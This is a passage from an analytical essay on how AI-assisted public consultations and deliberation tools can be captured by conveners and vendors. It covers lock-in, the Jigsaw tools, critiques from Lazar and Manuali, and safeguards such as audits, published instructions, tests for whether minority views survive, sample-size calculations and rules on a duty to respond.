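One reason is that taking part can look like consent. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Bowling Green exercise, held an online conversation among 2,400 Americans in 2025. In *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025), Green says the share who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40% to 68% after an hour. That is a real benefit for participants, but it isn't evidence that anyone in power listened. Officials can also treat participation itself as success. Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, promoting California's programme, write that having three engagements under way "proves that deliberative democracy works in California", although the third had opened only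 weeks earlier.

Apparent consent can weaken opponents' standing to object. Suppose a council asks residents to choose between two redevelopment plans, both of which demolish the same block of flats. Eight thousand people take part, and 70% prefer the first plan. When the tenants protest, the council can reply that thousands of residents were consulted, though it never asked anyone whether to demolish the flats. Once the flats are gone, no later vote can save them. Reisman (2025), in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, argues that AI cannot bestow legitimacy and can only help to draw it from the people who decide. In this example, residents expressed only a preference between two plans, which is much narrower than the approval the council claims.

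Dependence on a supplier develops more slowly. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, Carnegie Endowment, May 2026) describes how it begins. Public bodies with few technical staff write loose specifications, which vendors interpret liberally. The contracts contain accountability terms that nobody can enforce in practice, and the public bodies routinely waive or make poor use of their right to audit the algorithm. A few private companies control most of the infrastructure, so a commercial decision can take a tool away from a government or change how it works.

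Weinberg names no contracts, so it is hard to know how common these failures are. The account is still plausible, and it comes from someone who thinks AI can make deliberation larger and more inclusive. Weinberg compares the situation to privatising election infrastructure. The comparison is useful but somewhat strong, since most consultations, unlike elections, are only advisory.

The vendor also accumulates data and skills. After five years, it may hold the archive of residents' comments, sorted into its own categories, while the city's analysts have moved to other jobs. If a rival tool would cost $30,000 a year and switching to it would cost $100,000 once, the city saves money over a five-year contract by staying as long as the current vendor charges less than $50,000 a year. Much like the department with the youth budget, the vendor then makes the offer, and the city's fallback gets worse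 each year that nobody maintains an alternative.

### A free tool with real benefits

On September 22, 2026, Google announced its support for the Jigsaw Partner Program, which lets local governments run large online conversations at no operational cost. PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026) reports that projects similar to Bowling Green's are running in Chattanooga, Tennessee; Riverside, California; and Kitchener, Ontario. In Chattanooga, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, the tool identifies the parks and transport proposals with the broadest support, and a group of residents then develops them into policy.

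Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that AI saved the county 28 days of work on average, and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. The county's elected head says it used the results to approach the federal government about money for redeveloping the riverfront. These figures come from the vendor's own publicity. Even so, many counties could not afford this kind of analysis without AI, and might realistically run a much smaller consultation or none.

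The risk of lock-in is also lower than with a closed product, because Polis and Jigsaw's Sensemaker are both open source and a city can take the code elsewhere. But in Warren County, according to Google Cloud, Sensemaker used Google's Gemini model through Google's cloud service. A city that switched to another model would need staff who could set it up, and the new model might sort the same comments differently, making results hard to compare from year to year.

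Perspective, an earlier free tool from Jigsaw, scored how toxic a comment was likely to seem, and publishers, platforms and many researchers came to rely on it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. Researchers had already found that their results changed when Jigsaw retrained the model without telling them. Jigsaw gave users months of notice, and a company is entitled to stop offering a free product. A council that had built its public consultations around such a tool would still have to find a replacement or stop holding the consultations.

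Google has commercial reasons to help governments. It released a new AI guide for mayors in January 2026, and Axios' *Google revamps AI playbook for mayors* (2026) observed that whoever helps cities adopt AI could lock in years of government contracts. In October, four weeks after the Jigsaw announcement, Google launched a platform for federal, state and local agencies. The platform offers audit logs, and Google says it won't train its base models on customers' data without consent, according to MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026).

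None of this is evidence that Google has steered a public conversation. The more immediate concern is a conflict of interest. If residents had used a Google tool to discuss data centres in Colorado Springs, a company that builds data centres would have supplied the software that determined which objections looked important, and opponents would have found even a fair summary hard to trust.

### The objection from unequal power

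Lazar and Manuali have a more basic doubt about whether language models advance democratic values at all. They examined projects from roughly the year after GPT-4's release in 2023, which used AI to summarise opinions, combine them, represent people or facilitate discussion. They object that these experiments removed what makes politics difficult. Like jurors, the participants discussed questions that mostly didn't affect them directly, and no party or employer put pressure on them. Lazar and Manuali suspect that almost any method, including ordinary representative democracy, would look good under these conditions.

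This is a fair criticism of much of the laboratory research. A volunteer who ranks statements about speed limits has little to lose by compromising. The taxi and Uber drivers in Taiwan found points of agreement even though they had a great deal at stake. But Polis only mapped their votes, so the case provides little evidence about language models.

Lazar and Manuali also argue that people on the losing side need a reason to accept the result. Anyone can understand and check a majority vote, but nobody can inspect how a language model turned a thousand opinions into one statement, or reliably get the same statement again. The objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, because people rank the final statements themselves, but it applies fully to the drafts. A losing minority could accept the count and still reasonably ask why the statement it wanted was not among the options.

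Lazar and Manuali doubt that this missing statement would help much, because they think open democratic debate already produces enough proposals and the obstacle is competing interests. That may be true of national politics, where parties and newspapers put forward alternatives. It is less convincing for a county consultation, where most residents may see only the organisers' list.

Lazar and Manuali recommend keeping language models away from formal decisions and using them to improve informal public debate, for example by translating official information, moderating discussion or re-ranking social media feeds. These uses would be valuable, but unequal power would still be a problem. A company whose model ranks the feeds of a hundred million people has far more control over the public agenda than one that summarises comments for a county, and it is subject to fewer public rules. Lazar and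 Manuali hope for tools that free people from the platforms' own ranking systems, but someone would have to build and pay for those tools too.

### The objection from organised publics

Another criticism is that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to deliberation and random selection, and too little to lasting, organised groups such as unions, parties, churches and tenants' associations. Members of these groups learn to bargain and accept losses because they share interests and expect to deal with each other again, unlike strangers on a panel that disbands after two weekends.

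The members of ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota, include Muslim centres, rural groups, churches and child-care providers. They disagreed sharply about abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. The coalition held together because its leaders had spent years meeting and negotiating, and the following year it helped to win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. A statement that all the members could endorse would not have produced the same result, because they also needed enough loyalty to keep working together on other issues.

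Organised groups can also resist the kinds of control described above. They can demand that a missing option go on the ballot, hire someone to check the software, and return a year later to ask what the council did. The 30 members of a disbanded panel would find that much harder. On this view, a government that replaces organised opponents with a new sample of individuals for each question gets advice from people who cannot hold it to account.

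A stronger version of the criticism is that these tools are technological fixes that sideline mass politics. Officials can point to a dashboard of public opinion instead of answering a strike, a march or a lost by-election, and companies that pay for the tools may cheaply gain a reputation for being democratic. That could happen, but a consultation might also draw new people into politics. To find out, researchers would have to follow participants for a year or two and see whether they became more or less likely to vote, join a group or protest.

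Relying on organised groups is difficult because some are better organised than others. Property developers have permanent staff, while the tenants in one block may have only a group chat. A random sample gives the tenants' neighbours a say that no organisation would have secured for them. The two approaches can also work together. A union could use an AI mediator to find out what its members would accept, and a citizens' panel could hear evidence from the union. The criticism is strongest when a convener uses the panel as a reason not to deal with the union.

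### The comparison with hearings and lobbying

Defenders of AI-assisted deliberation can reply that the process is already captured without AI. Public hearings favour people with free evenings, and lobbyists meet officials in private. Ali and colleagues cite research that found interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural power, such as committee chairs. Donors evidently thought control of the agenda was worth paying for long before language models existed. A tool with some bias could therefore be an improvement. The Colorado Springs town hall, which had no AI, heard from about 40 people on two topics, while nearly 8,000 people in Warren County's AI-assisted process could raise almost anything.

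This reply is right that the comparison should be with real hearings. But a method that is less biased in each town can still be worse overall, because the errors of separate hearings may cancel out while those of a shared tool add up. Suppose 100 towns each spend $10 million on housing. Hearings distort each town's spending by 10%, in favour of developers in half the towns and against them in the rest. A shared AI tool distorts it by only 3%, but always in the developers' favour. Each town's error falls from $1 million to $300,000, so every town has a reason to adopt the tool, but developers' total net gain rises from zero to $30 million.

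Some kinds of capture are also easier to see than others. Anyone at a hearing can notice that employees from one company fill the front rows, but a resident reading an AI summary can't see who tailored their submission to the AI. The tool also doesn't usually replace lobbying. A developer whose plan does badly in an online consultation can still ask to meet the mayor before the council votes. A useful evaluation therefore compares the council's final decisions with and without the tool, taking into account whatever happens in private after the public has answered.

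## Safeguards against capture

In early 2026, Canada's innovation ministry published a summary of public responses on AI policy and named the language models it had used to categorise them. But BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that the ministry did not publish its instructions to the models or explain how it had judged that they categorised at least 90% of responses successfully. Without this information, Canadians could not check the result.

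### Open code and published instructions

Publishing a tool's code and instructions makes some kinds of manipulation risky, because anyone could find an instruction to play down objections or a default that hides themes mentioned by fewer than 2% of people. Open code is already normal for participation software. The OECD's *What can governments do?* reports that the ten platforms People Powered rated highest in 2025 were all open source. Publication costs little, but it also helps wealthy groups tailor their submissions to the tool.

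The OECD warns that calling an AI system "open source" can mislead, because the code is only one part of the system. Other parts include the training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A summarising tool's code may do little more than send comments to a company's model and ask for a neutral summary. Anyone can read that request, but any political leaning comes from the model's training and is stored in weights that the company keeps private. If the company replaces the model, the summaries can change without any change to the published code.

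Some models have open weights, which anyone can download. These models need testing too, because nobody can spot a bias by reading their billions of weights. Their advantage is that an auditor with the necessary skills and computers can keep a copy and run it on the same comments years later.

The published instructions also have to be the ones the convener used. The convener could give an outside body a dated copy of the instructions before the consultation opens, and save every output, including rejected ones. The saved outputs would expose officials who run a summary ten times and keep the one they like.

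### Public ownership and separate roles

Public ownership reduces dependence on a supplier. Weinberg wants governments and foundations to jointly fund open-source platforms, and laws to keep residents' comments under local jurisdiction and out of commercial use. Parts of this already exist. Britain's government builds Consult itself, and Enríquez and colleagues note that organisations using the participation platform Decidim can shape how it develops. In Finland, the University of Turku and the company SiloAI built Poro, a family of open models for European languages that runs on a public supercomputer.

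The main drawback of government ownership is that the government often convenes the deliberation too. A minister who dislikes a finding has more power over an in-house team than over a company with other clients. Joint ownership by several cities would weaken that power. Either arrangement needs permanent technical staff, whom public bodies struggle to hire and keep at the salaries they can offer.

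Separating the convener, toolmaker and auditor, as the American transplant system does, gives someone outside the project a reason to look for faults. Britain's transport department partly separated these roles by working with the Alan Turing Institute, which published a report on the department's consultation tool in December 2025 but had also helped to build it. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the report found the tool systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, whereas the department's own evaluation found similar accuracy across groups. One account may be mistaken, or they may describe different tests. An auditor who had no part in building the tool could resolve the discrepancy if given access to the data.

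Auditors can still be lenient towards whoever pays them. It would be safer for the public body to choose the auditor, and to make a real audit a condition of renewing the contract, as Weinberg recommends.

### Letting participants choose the question and the rule

A convener loses much of its control over the agenda if participants can choose the question. Partial precedents exist in Los Angeles, where wildfire survivors rated possible topics, and in the Pittsburgh food project, where participants decided how much each group's vote should count. Zaghouani proposes writing the agreed limits on a drafting system's weights into a signed "deliberation constitution".

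People who already know the options tend to favour whichever rule makes their own option win. In the town with three plans, the 60 northern residents would want a majority vote because it gives them plan A, and they have enough votes to insist on that rule. A group should therefore settle the rule before anyone proposes options, preferably by more than a bare majority. This takes time, since few people have compared the Nash rule with maximin. Settling the rule early also doesn't protect people whom the convener never recruited.

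Participants may also choose a question that the convener has no power to act on. A reasonable compromise is to let the convener set the subject and let participants add questions and options. The convener would publish a reason for each one it refuses. The right to add options is probably the most valuable part, because it rules out take-it-or-leave-it offers like the one on youth services.

### Summaries that people can trace and contest

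BCause, a discussion platform from De Liddo and colleagues, turns a meeting transcript into a map of questions, positions and arguments. A human curator corrects the map before it joins the online discussion, and the policy recommendations link back to the passages they came from. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a commercial tool that analyses small-group conversations while participants are still in the room and can correct the analysis.

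This kind of checking doesn't require AI. In 2022, Evanston, Illinois, obtained data showing that life expectancy in a mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city's average. Gordon (2026) recounts in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* that the city invited residents to examine the figures and add local knowledge before it published them. Gordon credits this with making residents willing to work with the city on the problem.

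Zaghouani gives an invented example of how people might contest an AI draft. Among 200 people discussing transport, 12 want better access for disabled passengers, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of them objects that their main point was wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The software offers three new versions of the clause, and the participant picks one. This keeps a point that a summary would have lost, but it also lets one person reword a statement on everyone's behalf, so the whole group needs to approve the final text.

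Zaghouani estimates that 5,000 participants would require about $80 for the AI and four hours of review by facilitators, but the staff costs could be higher. Each participant could make at least three challenges per round. If one in twenty made three, reviewing all 750 at five minutes each would take more than 60 hours. Software could settle some challenges, but most would still come from people with spare time. Tracing each clause to its contributors also threatens privacy and, as Zaghouani acknowledges, may discourage people from speaking frankly.

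Someone other than the convener should decide disputes. For AI-backed decisions in general, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends an impartial review within a set time and a public register of appeals and their outcomes. The register would show whether the same complaint kept recurring.

### A duty to answer

The safeguards so far protect the result, but a convener can still ignore it. A duty to respond to the result makes it harder to ignore quietly. *EU civic engagement* (Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, finds a mild version of this duty in the European Union. The European Commission's rules require 12-week consultations and summary reports that explain how officials used the public's comments. Compliance varies between proposals, and in 2019 the EU's own auditors criticised the Commission for giving limited feedback. The study recommends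 that institutions publish "statements of reasons" explaining how public input changed the options or why the institution rejected it.

An official can satisfy such a duty with a stock phrase, so the reason should at least address the argument behind the recommendation. The work is manageable if the duty covers only final recommendations. Officials could answer the 23 recommendations from Deschutes County in a few days, but not the 3,940 ideas from Bowling Green. The duty should also bind the office, not just the person who holds it. Under such a duty, Taiwan's new government in 2016 could still have dropped the rules on selling alcohol online, but it would have had to explain why.

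### How to audit a tool

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a range of audit methods, from reading the code to watching how a system behaves with real or simulated users. For a closed model, only the second kind can reveal much. A basic audit of a summarising tool could go as follows:

1. Save the model version, instructions, settings and responses from a real consultation.
2. Run the tool 20 times without changing anything, to see how much the output varies by chance.
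3. Change one thing at a time. Use a different model, reword the instructions in an equally reasonable way, or shuffle the order of the responses.
4. Look for differences larger than the chance variation in step 2.

If a theme appears with one model but not another, whether it gets into the report depends on which model the toolmaker chose. Agreement between models is less informative, because they may share a bias.

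In a small example from Canada, the ministry also used AI to summarise 32 reports from its expert advisers, and it published the reports. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) gave them to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. The experts had warned bluntly that Canada was failing to turn research into successful businesses, and some blamed slow government procurement. But the official summary presented balanced priorities with few trade-offs.

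Geist had asked specifically about disagreement, which may explain part of the difference. Officials could also have softened the text after the AI wrote it, and only the saved outputs would show whether they did. Nobody outside the government could repeat the exercise with the public's 64,600 answers because the ministry had not published them.

Rerunning a tool can show that the result depends on the method, but not which method is right. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a test in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents in four ways. They found no technical criterion for choosing among them. The convener has to make that choice, and should publish it before seeing any results.

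### Measuring whether minority views survive

Auditors can plant a minority view in a test set of responses and check whether it reaches the report. Suppose they add 50 differently worded warnings about ambulance delays to about 5,000 responses and run the tool 100 times. If the point appears in 60 reports, its survival rate is 60%. They would need to repeat this with dozens of other points, some of them in non-standard English, because a tool that reliably includes warnings about ambulances might still omit concerns about housing.

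Weinberg proposes barring any tool that protects dissenting and uncommon views less well than human analysts do. Human analysts are an imperfect benchmark, however, because if they read only a sample of 120 responses, as in the transport department's example, they would preserve a point as rare as the ambulance warning at most about 70% of the time. Measuring the human rate would be the most expensive part of the test, because several teams would have to analyse the same responses separately.

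Zaghouani suggests a cheaper measure, an "erasure" score, which adds up the following for every important criticism:

importance × (1 − similarity to the closest clause in the statement)

In the transport example, the disability group's concern has an importance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.52, so it adds about 0.41 to the score. Someone has to decide how important each criticism is, and software that compares texts can rate opposites such as "close the road" and "do not close the road" as very similar. Auditors can use the score to decide where to look, but people should make the final judgement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that AI judges matched participants' ratings poorly, and Zaghouani recommends human raters for questions of fairness.

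### How many groups a test of steering needs

To find out whether a tool changes what people decide, researchers have to assign groups at random to use the tool or to work without it. The number of groups needed in each arm of the trial is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The figure 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. Suppose groups are dividing a budget, and the share they give to one project has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from group to group. The researchers want to detect a shift of 5 points, close to the largest one in the charity experiments:

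2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 251

The trial therefore needs about 251 groups in each arm, or 502 in total. With five people per group, that is 2,510 participants. Paying them for a one-hour session would cost roughly $30,000 to $38,000 at the $12 to $15 an hour that Zaghouani budgets for online volunteers. A national government or a large vendor could easily afford that, but a small town probably couldn't.

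A pilot with 20 groups in each arm would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the same shift. Its margin of error would be about 12 points either way, so a report that it "found no evidence of steering" would be almost no evidence against a 5-point effect. Researchers need fewer groups if each group works both with and without the tool, as in the charity experiments, but habits from one session may carry over to the next.

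The calculation has to count groups rather than people. Zaghouani proposes a trial with 150 participants in each arm and treats them as independent, although they would have deliberated together. In groups of five, if half the variation in answers came from differences between groups, those 150 people would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones. Zaghouani calculates that at least 64 are needed to detect an effect twice as large, relative to the spread, as the one in the budget example.

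### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

Conveners often ask participants whether a process was fair, which is much easier than running a trial. But people are bad at noticing bias they agree with. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots were equally biased in opposite directions. Participants saw bias only in the chatbot that disagreed with them.

Suppose an AI facilitator favors a plan that 70 of 100 participants already support. Most of those 70 will probably rate the facilitator as fair, so its overall rating in a participant survey will look good. Comparing ratings from the plan's initial supporters and opponents would help, because much lower ratings from opponents would be a reason to investigate. Similar ratings would not show that the facilitator is unbiased, since both groups could miss a subtle bias and the survey would not include people outside the process.

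### Proposed standards

Weinberg wants an international certification scheme like those for election technology, with minimum requirements for transparency, auditing, minority views and control of data. Bodies such as the OECD or the International Organization for Standardization could set them. Certification would let hundreds of towns share the cost of a large trial. But it would cover only the version tested, so it should lapse when the toolmaker changes the model.

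Enríquez and colleagues call on governments to require civic platforms to disclose their use of AI, and on developers to keep AI assistance optional and accept independent evaluation. Zaghouani lists conditions that software could check from a system's records. Each minority group of views must get a minimum level of coverage, every clause must have an identifiable source, every challenge must get a reply on time, and the total erasure score must stay below a set limit. These would make good routine checks, but a convener could pass them all and still have asked an unfair question. ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civic freedoms, recommends publishing the whole impact assessment for an AI participation tool, then checking whether the predicted harms occurred.

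De Liddo and colleagues held five workshops to ask 35 practitioners from advocacy groups and other civic organisations what they needed. Four difficulties kept coming up: including everyone, reaching a shared understanding, making the process and its results clear, and fitting deliberation into existing institutions on a larger scale. The team drew 121 requirements from 12 imagined scenarios and condensed them to 36, including links from each report to its original sources.

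This kind of co-design is good at revealing everyday problems that developers miss. It is less likely to reveal abuses by organisers, because many people in such workshops run or promote participation themselves. The pilots were also too small to test fairness. At one, a panel discussion with an audience of 25, the software picked up a burst of "It will not work" reactions when the experts discussed an AI liability law. This helped the moderator, but it does not show that the tool treated everyone's reactions equally.

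### What is binding so far

No government or standards body appears to have adopted binding rules specifically for AI deliberation tools. Weinberg wrote in May 2026 that no established international standard or certification existed. The OECD recommends audits, public registers, ways to seek redress and contracts that avoid lock-in, but these recommendations are not binding.

Some binding rules cover related matters. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems intended to influence elections, referendums or voting behaviour as high-risk, but its list does not name consultation or deliberation tools. The Commission's feedback rules apply to consultations whether or not they use AI. California's new law restricts who may choose a topic and requires yearly reports, but sets no test for the software. Since 2022 the Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms that also explains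 how to object to a decision based on one. A council that buys a deliberation tool today therefore has to write most of its protections into the contract, including the right to run the tests above.

| Route of capture | Most useful safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a question or option | Participants can add their own | People whom nobody recruited cannot |
| Drafts or summaries that lean one way | Reruns with other models and instructions | The models may share a bias |
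| Losing minority views | Planted responses and a right to challenge | People with spare time make most challenges |
| Secret instructions, or choosing the most convenient summary | Instructions lodged in advance and every output saved | Nobody may check the records |
| Steering a live discussion | A randomised trial with enough groups | The toolmaker may change the model afterwards |
| Dependence on one supplier | Open weights and shared public ownership | Governments may control the tool themselves |
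| Ignoring the result | Written reasons by a fixed date | The reasons may be empty |
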